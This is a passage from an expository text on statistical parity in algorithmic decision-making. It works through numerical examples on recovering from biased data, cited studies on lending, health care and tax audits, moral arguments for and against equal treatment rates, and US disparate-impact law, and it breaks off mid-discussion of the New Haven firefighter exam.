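The thresholds on X are therefore 3 + λ/(2(1 − p)) and 4 − λ/(2p). Because X has the same distribution in both groups, equal treatment rates require equal thresholds. Setting them equal gives λ = 2p(1 − p), and both thresholds become

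3 + p.

Parity removes the difference between the groups but not all of the bias. If the minority makes up 20% of the population, everyone needs an X above 3.2 to get care. Some minority patients who would benefit still go without, and now some majority patients do too.

In this example X follows a standard normal distribution, so we can calculate the real health gain. With a minority of 20%, the biased policy achieves 82% of the gain possible with correct scores, and parity raises this share to 84%. With two groups of equal size, parity lowers the share from 55% to 46%, because a threshold of 3.5 excludes most of the majority patients who would benefit. But if the number of places is fixed, parity removes the bias completely. The physician's error doesn't change the ranking within either group, so treating the same share of each group, highest X first, selects the same people as correct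 scores would.

Biased scoring distorts the estimated benefit of care only if the error differs between treated and untreated patients. A physician who took one point off every minority patient's score, treated or not, would leave the estimate unchanged. In the formula of Cui and colleagues, the physician scores minority patients one point too low after treatment and one point too high without it, which understates the benefit. The records would look the same if care really did less for minority patients. In that case, 4 would be the right threshold for them, and parity would direct care to the wrong patients.

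### When a fairness constraint recovers the better policy

A constraint can sometimes lead a learning algorithm to exactly the policy it would have found with correct records. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, explain that this can fail if the best policy violates the constraint on the biased records, or if another policy that meets the constraint looks more accurate on them. They assume that the best policy accepts the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in each, which makes the base rates equal. If the best policy treats the groups at different rates, as in the running example, parity cannot recover it.

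Their main theorem concerns equal true positive rates. In their model, errors affect B's successes at random, regardless of features. The successes left in the records are therefore representative, so the true positive rate measured on them is correct. Equal error rates are less robust. In the example with 100 applicants, treating the strong applicants in both groups gives a false positive rate of 20% in each. In the records, B's rate appears to be 40%, because half of B's successful participants are recorded as failures.

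Blum and Stangl concluded that parity is inadequate, and their counterexample is convincing for missing records. Suppose half of group A and half of group B would succeed, prediction is perfect, and half of B's successes are missing from the records. The right policy treats half of A but only a third of the recorded members of B, so it seems to violate parity.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, reached a result more favourable to parity and gave necessary and sufficient conditions for it. Their proof seems to average treatment rates over the original population rather than the thinned one, which would explain why the counterexample does not arise. A decision maker can do the same by counting all applicants, including those without a recorded outcome.

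If the only error is that B's successes appear as failures, parity and equal true positive rates recover the best policy under the same condition:

1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η).

Here r is B's share of the population, ν is the share of B's successes recorded as failures, and η is the share of people whose outcome differs from the best prediction. In the example above, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.24. If B made up 80% of the applicants, the right side would be 0.64, and the most accurate policy with parity on the records would refuse everyone. Recovery therefore works best when the group with the faulty records is small.

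Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, also studied errors in the advantaged group's records. Combining their results with the ones above shows when a policy that really meets a criterion will also appear to meet it:

| Error in the records | Parity | Equal true positive rates | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of B's successes appear as failures | yes | yes | no |
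| Some of B's successes are missing | only if the count includes everyone | yes | yes |
| Some of A's failures appear as successes | yes | no | no |

Parity does not use outcomes, so wrong outcomes cannot affect the measured gap, but wrong features can. If a test understates the ability of B's members, a policy learned from the faulty scores will generally violate parity when applied to correct scores.

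A policy can also meet parity without being the best policy. The recovery theorems rely on a clear gap between likely successes and likely failures, so that a small shift in the cut-off changes no decisions. With continuous scores, Liao and Naghizadeh find that under-recording B's successes raises the thresholds for both groups, as in the physician example. Under mild conditions, the disadvantaged group's threshold rises faster with parity than with equal true positive rates. But using no constraint can be worse. When they artificially lowered Black borrowers' repayment rates in US credit data, the most profitable unconstrained rule soon excluded Black applicants altogether. Every fairness constraint they tested prevented this.

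Sharma and Deshpande extend recovery to arbitrary populations if the policy may abstain on uncertain cases. Their theorem for this case covers equal true positive rates, so it does not directly help a decision maker who requires parity.

### Evidence from data with correct outcomes

Testing these ideas requires data with both the biased and the correct outcomes, which few datasets contain. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) simulated such data in *Unlocking Fairness*. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), they added increasing amounts of label bias and selection bias, then tested six models on both biased and unbiased outcomes. They focused on parity and argued that the conflict between fairness and accuracy is a false notion. This is too strong as a general claim, because it depends on the correct outcomes being close to parity.

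*ABCFair* (2024) used a dataset on school performance with both biased and unbiased outcomes. As fairness increased, models trained on the biased outcomes became less accurate on those outcomes, as is usual, but more accurate on the unbiased ones. The methods that did best on the biased outcomes did worse on the unbiased ones. This is evidence that standard comparisons can rank methods in the wrong order, though it comes from a single dataset.

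Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that for any biased data there are ideal distributions on which the same classifier is both fair and optimally accurate. Their work concerns true positive rates rather than parity. Because such distributions always exist, their existence is no evidence that the real population follows one.

A decision maker who knows how the errors arose can correct them directly. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume a particular relation between biased and correct outcomes and use it to weight the training examples. Blum and Stangl show how a simpler reweighting, which matches B's share of successes to A's, can fail. Suppose a quarter of B would succeed, but half of these successes are recorded as failures and two thirds of B's real failures are missing.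 The records still show a success rate of 25%, so this reweighting changes nothing.

When several annotators label the same cases, the correction can also be made earlier, as their labels are combined. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) derives the combination rule that has the lowest error while keeping the parity gap within a chosen limit. Parity in the combined labels does not guarantee parity in decisions based on them, because a policy's treatment rates also depend on its cut-off.

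### Changing the target

Sometimes the best remedy is to predict a different outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted medical costs as a proxy for need. Health systems spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. As a result, at the score that led to automatic selection for the extra-care programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

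The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit that checked only its cost predictions would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that selecting equally sick patients at equal rates would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined costs with health. At a given score, Black patients had been sicker than white patients, and the new target reduced that gap by 84%.

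Equal treatment rates would have made this case worse by reducing Black patients' share of the places from 17.7% to about 12%, their share of the people in the study. They were already receiving extra care at a higher rate than white patients, but that rate was still too low for their greater need.

### Learning from one's own decisions

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows that mistakes in a lending policy with a strict cut-off can persist, because lenders see repayment only on the loans they approve. If weak applicants in the running example really succeeded with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, a lender that approved only strong applicants would not learn this from its new data, however much it collected.

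They illustrated this with US credit scores and a lender that needs at least 70% of its loans repaid. The lender first approved only applicants above a cut-off score, then learned a new policy from 10,000 sampled scores. When the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, the learned policies satisfied parity but were essentially useless to the lender.

An exploring policy solves this by giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval, which creates the overlap needed for estimation. In the running example, giving a place to one weak applicant in twenty adds about 5.5 places. If the original estimate of 0.3 was right, this lowers accuracy by about 1.1 points.

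Kilbertus and colleagues compared exploring policies with a strict cut-off on the COMPAS data, where the policies learned over repeated rounds when to release defendants. The strict cut-off was slightly better at first. After about 100 rounds, the exploring policies had produced more total benefit, even counting the losses from exploration. They also had smaller parity gaps without a fairness constraint, and requiring full parity then reduced the benefit. The experiment treated the COMPAS records as the truth, although past detention decisions probably affected which outcomes they contain.

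Parity can lead to some exploration. In the running example, the most accurate policy with parity gives places to 30 weak members of B, so the programme would find out how they perform. A decision maker who instead reaches parity by refusing more members of A learns nothing new about B. Deliberate exploration is more reliable, but releasing defendants or refusing loans at random needs its own justification.

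### When equal approval rates help or harm borrowers later

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how one round of lending changes people's credit scores. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, while the score of someone who is refused stays the same. In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. The expected change for a borrower who repays with probability ρ is

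75ρ − 150(1 − ρ),

which is positive if ρ is above two thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even only at ρ = 0.8. Applicants between these two values would on average gain from a loan that the lender prefers to refuse.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 20 would repay a loan with probability 0.9, 30 with probability 0.7 and 50 with probability 0.4. The expected changes from a loan for each person in these subgroups are +52.5, +7.5 and −60 points respectively. The lender approves the most reliable applicants first.

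| Approval rate in the group | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 20% (the lender's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 50% | +12.75 |
| 60% | +6.75 |
| 71.25% | 0 |
| 80% | −5.25 |

If parity raises the group's approval rate from 20% to 50%, its average score improves by more than it would without parity. At 60% the average still rises, but by less than it would at 20%. Above about 71%, lending lowers the average. The other group's repayment prospects largely determine the common rate, especially if that group is much larger, so parity can raise a small group's approval rate well past the point where more loans help it.

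Liu and colleagues found such harm in their simulation with US credit scores. With the four-to-one loss, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal true positive rates had about the same effect on their average score as maximizing profit. The model covers only one round and leaves out other effects of a loan, such as what the borrower buys with it. Liu and colleagues also found that fairness constraints help in a wider range of cases when scores contain measurement errors. For example, if a group's recorded scores are too low, a lender that relies on those scores refuses people who would have repaid, and a higher approval rate gives some of them loans.

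### When treatment raises later base rates

Training may improve people's prospects even if they fail at first. Suppose the same people apply to the programme in the running example every year, and a weak applicant who gets a place has a 0.2 probability of becoming strong by the next year. The strong-only policy never treats weak applicants, so group B stays at 30 strong members. Under parity, 30 weak members of B get places in the first year and 6 of them become strong. The gap in strong members between the groups shrinks by a fifth each year. After five years B has about 50 strong members, and parity lowers accuracy by 2 points instead of 6.

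A temporary requirement could be enough in such a case. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2018) models workers who decide whether to invest in skills based partly on how employers see their group. In the model, employers must hire from each group at equal rates for temporary jobs but may choose freely for permanent ones. Good performance in the temporary jobs improves the disadvantaged group's reputation, which encourages more of its members to invest, and the requirement can eventually end.

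Parity can also weaken the incentive to acquire skills. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, showed that equal rates of assignment to good jobs may lead employers to lower their standards for one group. Its members may then acquire fewer skills, which keeps employers' low expectations accurate. Whether parity narrows differences in base rates depends on whether the additional places build skills or reduce the reward for having them. An office can check this by comparing the later results of people just above and just below its cut-offs.

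## Arguments for and against equal treatment rates

A decision maker can use equal treatment rates as a goal to weigh against other goals, a constraint that every acceptable policy must meet, or sufficient proof that a policy is fair. Most objections are convincing against one of these uses but not against all three.

### Differences that come from injustice

The most common moral argument for parity is based on the causes of unequal base rates. If group B has fewer strong applicants because its members went to worse schools, a policy that treats only strong applicants extends the effects of those schools to another part of the members' lives.

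Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, describe people as being born with some potential, developing it into abilities, and then showing those abilities in tests or CVs that a decision maker can see. Groups can come to differ while people develop their abilities, which the paper calls life's bias, or when someone measures those abilities, which it calls measurement bias. In an example the paper takes from Reuben Binns, women have worse repayment records than men. The cause may be measurement bias, if lenders allowed men more delays, or life's bias, if more women are single parents and find it harder to repay.

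One argument for equal treatment rates is that nobody should lose a place because of a biased test or a bad school, since nobody chooses either. An individual may be responsible for having studied too little, but this is harder to say of a whole group. If two groups have the same potential and one studies less on average, something outside its members' control probably explains the difference.

This suggests requiring parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has caused a difference between them. People who accept this rule may still disagree about when it applies, because theories of justice differ on what is unjust. Luck egalitarians object to inequalities for which people are not responsible. John Rawls's theory allows some inequalities that reflect natural talent, provided they benefit the worst-off. Some philosophers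 think that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if the habit is more common in one culture and raises its children's test scores.

Hertweck and colleagues then reject the rule with a medical counterexample. In it, discrimination has forced many mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so their children have a higher risk of a severe congenital disorder. A prenatal therapy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a test predicts perfectly who needs it. Suppose 2% of one group and 1% of the other need the therapy. Parity would require withholding it from some children who need it or giving it to some who don't. Without parity, everyone gets the treatment that is best for them, so nobody has a complaint.

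A defender of parity can reply that healthy people do not want this therapy, whereas most applicants want a university place. Hertweck and colleagues point out that this is a difference of degree, because a course that is too demanding may also harm a student. Still, the reply seems right for goods that would benefit nearly everyone who competes for them. An unjust history is a good reason to make parity a goal for such goods, but it does not justify ignoring a medical need, even one that injustice caused.

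Even then, parity harms some individuals. With 90 places in the running example, 15 strong members of A lose places, though they did not create B's bad schools. They may owe part of their strength to better schools, which weakens their claim, but a policy based only on group membership does not distinguish those who benefited from those who did not.

### Equal access to a scarce good

Parity can also seem right when no injustice caused the difference between groups. Hertweck and colleagues imagine rescue drones after a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other mostly in the suburbs, where a drone is less likely to find someone to save. Sending nearly all the drones to the city would maximize the number of rescues. They argue that everyone equally deserves to be saved, wherever they live, so both groups should have the same chance of being rescued.

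This reasoning supports equal outcomes more directly than equal treatment rates. Suppose 1,000 people are in danger in each area and there are 200 flights. Each flight saves one person with probability 0.5 in the city and 0.25 in the suburbs.

| Policy | Flights, city / suburbs | People saved, city / suburbs | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most rescues | 200 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 |
| Equal treatment rates | 100 / 100 | 50 / 25 | 75 |
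| Equal chance of rescue | 67 / 133 | 33 / 33 | 67 |

Under equal treatment rates, people in the suburbs still have only half the chance of rescue. If the chance of rescue is what matters, the drone case supports value fairness. Action fairness fits better when people have a claim to the action itself, such as a hearing or an interview.

The obvious objection is that equal treatment rates lead to 25 more deaths here. Hertweck and colleagues accept that this matters and conclude that the best policy lies somewhere between the extremes. Their case therefore supports equal access as a goal, but not as a strict constraint.

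### Checking decisions without outcomes

A more practical argument for equal treatment rates is that an auditor can measure them without relying on records of who succeeded. This helps when the people who recorded the outcomes may have been biased. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends parity when flawed measurement makes the outcome data unreliable.

However, decision makers can also easily meet a requirement that ignores outcomes without making good decisions. The same survey notes that they can game several fairness criteria, and parity particularly easily. An auditor can therefore treat a large gap in treatment rates as a reason to investigate, but cannot conclude from a small one that the decisions were good.

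### What equal rates can hide

Dwork and colleagues describe three ways a policy can meet parity and still treat people badly. One of them can happen without bad intent. Suppose one culture steers its most talented students towards engineering and another steers them towards finance. An employer who looks for finance graduates may hire from both groups at the same rate and still miss the most talented members of the first group.

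The other two can be deliberate. A decision maker may pick unqualified members of a group in order to use their failures to justify excluding the group later. An advertiser may show an offer to both groups at the same rate, but choose the members of one group who are least likely to want it.

In the running example, a hostile programme could give 45 places to strong members of A and 45 to weak members of B. The treatment rates would be equal, but 80% of the people treated in A would succeed and only 30% in B. Accuracy would be 52%, compared with 67% if the programme took the strongest applicants in each group.

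The remedy is to require selection on merit within each group as well as equal rates. An auditor cannot check this just by comparing the groups' success rates, because honest selection would also produce a difference, of 80% against 63%. The programme's failure to select on merit in B shows in a success rate of 30% there, instead of the 63% that honest selection would produce. Detecting this shortfall requires outcome data or at least trustworthy predictions, so the auditor loses much of the practical advantage of parity. The objection shows that parity is not a sufficient test, but it does little to weaken the case for parity as a goal or a constraint, since the best policy with equal rates already takes the strongest applicants in each group.

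Parity on each attribute separately can also hide unequal treatment of combined groups, as in the earlier example where only Swiss women and foreign men got places. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, proposed checking a large collection of subgroups at once. Their measure for each subgroup is

(share of the population) × |subgroup's treatment rate − overall treatment rate|.

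In the Swiss example, each of the four combined groups makes up a quarter of the population and has a rate 50 points from the average, so the measure is 12.5 points. Weighting by size reflects how little a sample can show about small groups, but it also gives them little protection. If the overall rate is 50% and a subgroup with 1% of the population is never treated, the measure is only half a point.

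No audit can reliably check every combination of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 10,000 people has an average of about ten in each. With a treatment rate of 45%, the standard error in a group of ten is about 16 percentage points. Kearns and colleagues also proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, although heuristics can work in practice. Someone therefore has to decide which combinations matter most. The objection shows that parity on single attributes is not enough, but parity among the chosen combinations remains a reasonable aim.

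### Can a fair policy have unequal rates?

Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that almost none of the usual statistical criteria are necessary for fairness. He imagines people assigned to rooms, each carrying a coin with a known bias. An algorithm reads the bias from each coin and predicts heads if heads is more likely than tails. It seems perfectly fair because it uses the best possible information and does not use the room a person is in.

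Suppose that each person in two rooms holds a coin, and an algorithm predicts heads when the coin's probability of heads is above 0.5. In the first room, 60 coins have a probability of 0.7 and 40 have a probability of 0.2. In the second, 50 have a probability of 0.6 and 50 have a probability of 0.4. Both rooms have a base rate of 50%, but the algorithm predicts heads for 60% of the people in the first room and 50% in the second, so it violates parity. Its error rates also differ between the rooms. Of the criteria Hedden considers, only calibration within groups remains a possible requirement of fairness.

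This is a convincing argument that a gap does not prove a prediction unfair, and so that parity is not a universal constraint on predictions. But no decision depends on the coin predictions, and no history of injustice determined who got which coin. A defender of parity can accept that the algorithm is fair and still ask whether a college or an employment office should distribute places according to such predictions. The coin example therefore does not show that parity is a bad goal for decisions about scarce goods.

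### Policies that are worse on every count

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that fairness constraints can harm the groups they are supposed to protect. They distinguish decisions like diabetes screening, where people broadly agree on what a good policy is, from decisions like college admissions, where they do not.

The objection to parity is very strong in the screening case, because equal screening rates move each group away from the cut-off that is best for its members, and nobody benefits.

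A college may value both academic preparation and diversity but disagree internally about how to weigh them. A policy is strongly dominated if some feasible alternative is better whatever the weights. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove that several common fairness criteria almost always lead to dominated policies, meaning the college could have admitted a class that was both better prepared and more diverse. One criterion requires the college to admit every applicant with the same probability. They draw on *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022), which proved such results for causal definitions of fairness.

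Critics should not assume that these results cover equal treatment rates, which need no causal definition. In the running example with 90 places, the highest number of expected successes depends on how many places go to B:

| Places for B | Places for A | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 67 |
| 30 | 60 | 72 |
| 45 | 45 | 64.5 |
| 60 | 30 | 57 |

Suppose the programme's goals are both more successes and more places for B. Giving B only 20 places is dominated, because giving it 30 would be better on both counts. Parity, with 45 places each, is not dominated, because any policy that does better on one count does worse on the other.

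The result changes if the most effective policy already favours B. In the earlier version of the example, where weak applicants gain more from a place, the most effective policy adds 18 jobs and gives B about 57 of the 90 places. Parity adds only 17.5 jobs and gives B only 45 places. A decision maker who wants to help a disadvantaged group should therefore check whether parity would raise or lower that group's share before imposing it.

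A related objection is that a programme can equalise treatment rates by levelling down, which means making some people worse off and nobody better off. The programme could reach parity by cutting A's places from 60 to 30 and leaving B's at 30, or by closing. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many methods achieve fairness in this way, and that designers should instead raise every group to an acceptable minimum.

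Some egalitarians reply that equality has value even when it helps nobody, but few would think this value justifies closing a useful programme. A better reply is to add a condition that no group may lose places unless another gains them. Giving each group 60 places meets this condition and takes nothing from A. Splitting a fixed total of 90 equally also meets it, because the 15 places A loses go to B, which is redistribution rather than levelling down. The objection therefore defeats parity as the only requirement, but a rule that includes this condition can avoid it.

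### Which features can justify a gap

Conditional parity seems like a natural compromise because it allows gaps in treatment rates that come from a legitimate ground and forbids all others. It also gives sensible answers in both of Hertweck and colleagues' cases. Treating every child who needs therapy and no others satisfies it if the disorder is a legitimate ground for therapy. It also forbids sending every drone to the city, provided that living in a suburb is not a legitimate ground for leaving someone to drown.

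These answers depend on two ideas of legitimacy. A feature can be legitimate because of how people came to have it, or because it determines what they need or deserve from this decision. The disorder is not legitimate in the first sense, because its unequal distribution is unjust, but it is in the second. Test scores are harder to judge because they may reflect worse schools and also show whether a student can follow the course. An institution that accepts them should be able to explain why their relevance to the course outweighs the influence of worse schools.

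Conditional parity also treats each feature as entirely legitimate or entirely illegitimate, although the causes of a group difference are usually mixed. Suppose that 20 points of the 30-point difference in strength between A and B come from expensive private tuition, and the rest from choices that everyone accepts as fair. Conditional parity allows the full 30-point gap if strength counts as legitimate and no gap if it doesn't. A decision maker who believes these figures could instead allow an overall gap of up to 10 points. Nobody can measure the causes that precisely, but arguing about the size of the allowed gap is at least closer to the real disagreement, which is over how much of the difference is fair.

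Conditional parity becomes weaker with each additional feature counted as legitimate, until it requires little more than ignoring the sensitive attribute. It is therefore most credible as a constraint if the decision maker names and justifies the features before seeing which of them would remove the gap in treatment rates.

### Asking people what parity is worth

In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) reject fixed fairness criteria and ask people how much benefit they would give up for more equal treatment. Their example is a programme that pays for rides to court for people who may face arrest and jail if they miss a court date. A policy that achieves the most appearances for the money spent favours people who live near the courthouse, because their rides cost less.

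They estimated the effect with records of 65,193 court dates from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. They assumed that everyone who gets a ride appears in court and that rides cost $5 per mile in each direction. With an annual budget of $50,000, the most effective policy would spend an average of $6.86 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client.

Their method maximizes the benefit of a policy minus a penalty for unequal spending:

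benefit − Σ λ_g · |average spending in group g − average spending overall|.

The sum runs over the groups, and the weights λ_g represent how much people care about equality. In the earlier derivation of the best policy, λ took whatever value was needed to reach parity. Here people choose the weights, so the resulting policy may bring treatment rates only part of the way to parity, or no closer at all.

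In the running example, with 90 places, moving one place from a strong member of A to a weak member of B closes the parity gap by two points and loses half an expected success. Closing the full 30-point gap therefore loses 7.5 expected successes. If the penalty is on the parity gap, someone willing to lose ten successes for parity should choose it, while someone willing to lose only five should keep the original policy.

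Chohlas-Wood and colleagues surveyed 297 Americans who were similar to US adults in sex, age and ethnicity. Respondents read about a hypothetical area with 5,000 Black and 5,000 white clients. Without a ride, each client had a 75% chance of appearing in court, and Black clients lived farther from court on average. Respondents chose among five ways to spend $50,000. One produced the most appearances, and another spent equal amounts on the two groups.

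The vast majority were willing to lose some appearances in order to spend more on Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both chose close to equal spending on average, but preferences varied widely within each party. This is good evidence that many people value equality for its own sake but disagree about how much.

It is weaker evidence for any particular weight. In an earlier version of *Learning to Be Fair* (2021), 136 respondents chose how to divide the number of rides instead of the money, and the average choice was about half for each group. The two results cannot both reflect one stable preference, because rides for Black clients cost more, so an equal number of rides means unequal spending. Respondents may simply have liked an even split of whatever quantity they saw. Equal spending was also the middle option in the later survey. Some respondents saw the options in ascending order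 and others in descending order, but this cannot remove a preference for the middle.

A deeper objection is that fairness rules exist partly to protect minorities from majority preferences, and a survey of the general public may give little weight to the people who need the rides. Asking clients as well would help, but someone would still have to decide how much each group's answers count. The approach still provides a strong argument against strict parity, because it makes people consider what would be lost to gain the last few points of equality.

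### Audits and other burdens

Most arguments for equal treatment rates concern treatments that people want. Equal access to a burden such as a tax audit has no value, and raising one group's rate to match another's may only create more hardship. People who bear the burden for no good reason have the strongest complaint.

US tax audits show how a gap in treatment rates can still reveal a problem. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. They estimated race from names and neighbourhoods because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record it. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it did not use race to select returns.

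Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-income workers. Black claimants were audited more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts, so larger amounts of unpaid tax did not explain the gap. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. The table shows their main estimates for people claiming the credit, with the total number of audits held fixed.

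| How the IRS chooses audits | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest predicted underreporting of all taxes | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The racial gap in audit rates reverses when audits target all unpaid tax instead of overclaimed credits. Overclaimed credits mainly involve mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim, and these are more common among Black claimants. Targeting all unpaid tax instead selects people who hide large business incomes, most of whom are not Black. The average underreporting on the selected returns also rises, from $5,952 to $10,164. Auditing a return with substantial business income costs about $370 instead of $23, but the extra tax detected is much larger than the extra cost.

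Checking for parity would have been useful here because it would have led the IRS to examine its target, but parity is less convincing as the solution. Choosing roughly 42% of audits by predicted credit overclaims and 58% by predicted total underreporting would equalize the rates at about 1.45%. The average underreporting per audit would then be about $8,400, which is more than if the IRS targeted credits alone but about $1,800 less than if it targeted only total underreporting. The IRS would also have to audit more Black claimants than it would if it targeted only total underreporting.

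When a decision imposes a burden, equal error rates often capture the complaint of unfairness better than equal treatment rates, because they compare how often innocent people in each group are affected. Some people close to such decisions seem to agree. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), participants judged criteria for an algorithm that labels families as high risk. Equal error rates had 66.7% support, compared with 43.3% for labelling equal shares of each group as high risk. Participants could support both, so support for equal error rates does not imply that they thought a gap in treatment rates was harmless.

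## Treatment-rate tests in law and in deployed systems

The law mostly treats a gap in treatment rates as the tax audit study did, as a reason to examine a decision rule more closely, and rarely requires equal rates. In US employment law, a large gap can force an employer to justify the rule that caused it, but the employer cannot legally close the gap by using a different test cut-off for each race.

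### The four-fifths rule

The best-known legal test of treatment rates comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) adopted in 1978 with three other federal bodies. The guidelines compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. A ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and a higher ratio generally does not.

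Suppose the running example is an employer choosing among job applicants. The strong-only policy selects 30% of group B and 60% of group A, so the ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.5. The table shows the most accurate ways to raise this ratio.

| Policy | Selected in A | Selected in B | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong only | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 74.5% |
| Four-fifths, number of places free | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 70.9% |
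| Parity, number of places free | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 68.5% |
| Four-fifths, 90 places | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 69.5% |
| Parity, 90 places | 45 | 45 | 1.00 | 67.0% |

The four-fifths rule therefore requires less than action fairness. When the number of places is not fixed, meeting the rule means selecting 18 more people from B, rather than the 30 more needed for equal selection rates.

The guidelines allow agencies to disregard a ratio below four-fifths when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. For example, if an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but giving one of the men's jobs to a woman would make the rates equal. Agencies can also find adverse impact when the ratio is above four-fifths, if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and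 45% give a ratio of 0.9, but the gap is about seven times its standard error.

Another exception covers employers whose recruiting has made their applicant pool unusual. If a recruitment drive brought in 70 more weak applicants from B, the strong-only policy would still hire 30 people from B, but the group's selection rate would fall from 30% to about 18%. Without the exception, the employer would do worse on the test because it had invited more people to apply.

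The guidelines also say that agencies will usually not examine the separate parts of a selection process if the process as a whole has no adverse impact. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), however, the Supreme Court held that employers cannot use the overall result as a defence in court. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates had passed a written test for promotion, and the state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Court reasoned that the law protects each person's opportunity, including that of a Black candidate who failed the test. An employer may therefore be liable even if its overall selection rates are equal or favour the claimants' group.

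### From a gap to liability

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, neither of which was significantly related to doing the job well.

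Congress wrote the rules of proof into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, when it amended the statute in 1991. The text in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995) sets out three steps:

1. The person complaining must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
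3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by identifying an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt.

Selection rates matter mainly at the first step. In the running example, a rejected member of B could cite the ratio of 0.5 and the test of strength that causes it. The employer would answer that strong applicants succeed 80% of the time and weak ones 30%.

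At the third step, the alternative has to serve the employer's needs about as well as the original practice, so it matters how much accuracy is lost by narrowing the gap. With the information in the example, raising the ratio to four-fifths lowers accuracy by at least 3.6 percentage points, so the employer could argue that no equivalent alternative exists. The plaintiff's case would be stronger where parity barely reduces accuracy, or where another test predicts success equally well with a smaller gap. A plaintiff could use a fairness–accuracy frontier as evidence at this step if the policies on it are lawful.

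The statute also states that nothing in it requires preferential treatment because of an imbalance between an employer's workforce and the wider population. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court warned that if raw statistics were enough for a claim, many employers would have no practical option except racial quotas. This is why courts consider the causes of a gap and the justifications for it before attaching any consequence to it.

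### Why separate cut-offs may be unlawful

The most accurate way to equalize treatment rates is to use a different cut-off for each group. Since 1991, the U.S. Code has made it unlawful to adjust scores on employment tests, "use different cutoff scores" for them or otherwise alter their results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In the running example, parity requires cut-offs of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. If the predictions come from an employment test, an employer who applied those cut-offs by race would violate the ban.

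The ban responded to a practice of the federal employment service, which had reported General Aptitude Test Battery scores as percentiles within a jobseeker's own racial group and referred people to employers partly on that basis. The National Academies found that Black jobseekers' average scores were substantially lower than the majority's, so percentiles within groups raised their chances of a referral. Bearth and colleagues use a similar method, replacing each feature with a person's rank within their own group. Their method is reasonable for assigning Swiss jobseekers to courses, but it could be illegal for a US employer to score applicants this way.

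An employer may also break the law by discarding a test because of its effect on treatment rates. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant. About 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates, so the pass rates for Black and Hispanic candidates were both far below four-fifths of the white rate. The city threw out the results, partly because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and candidates who had done well sued.

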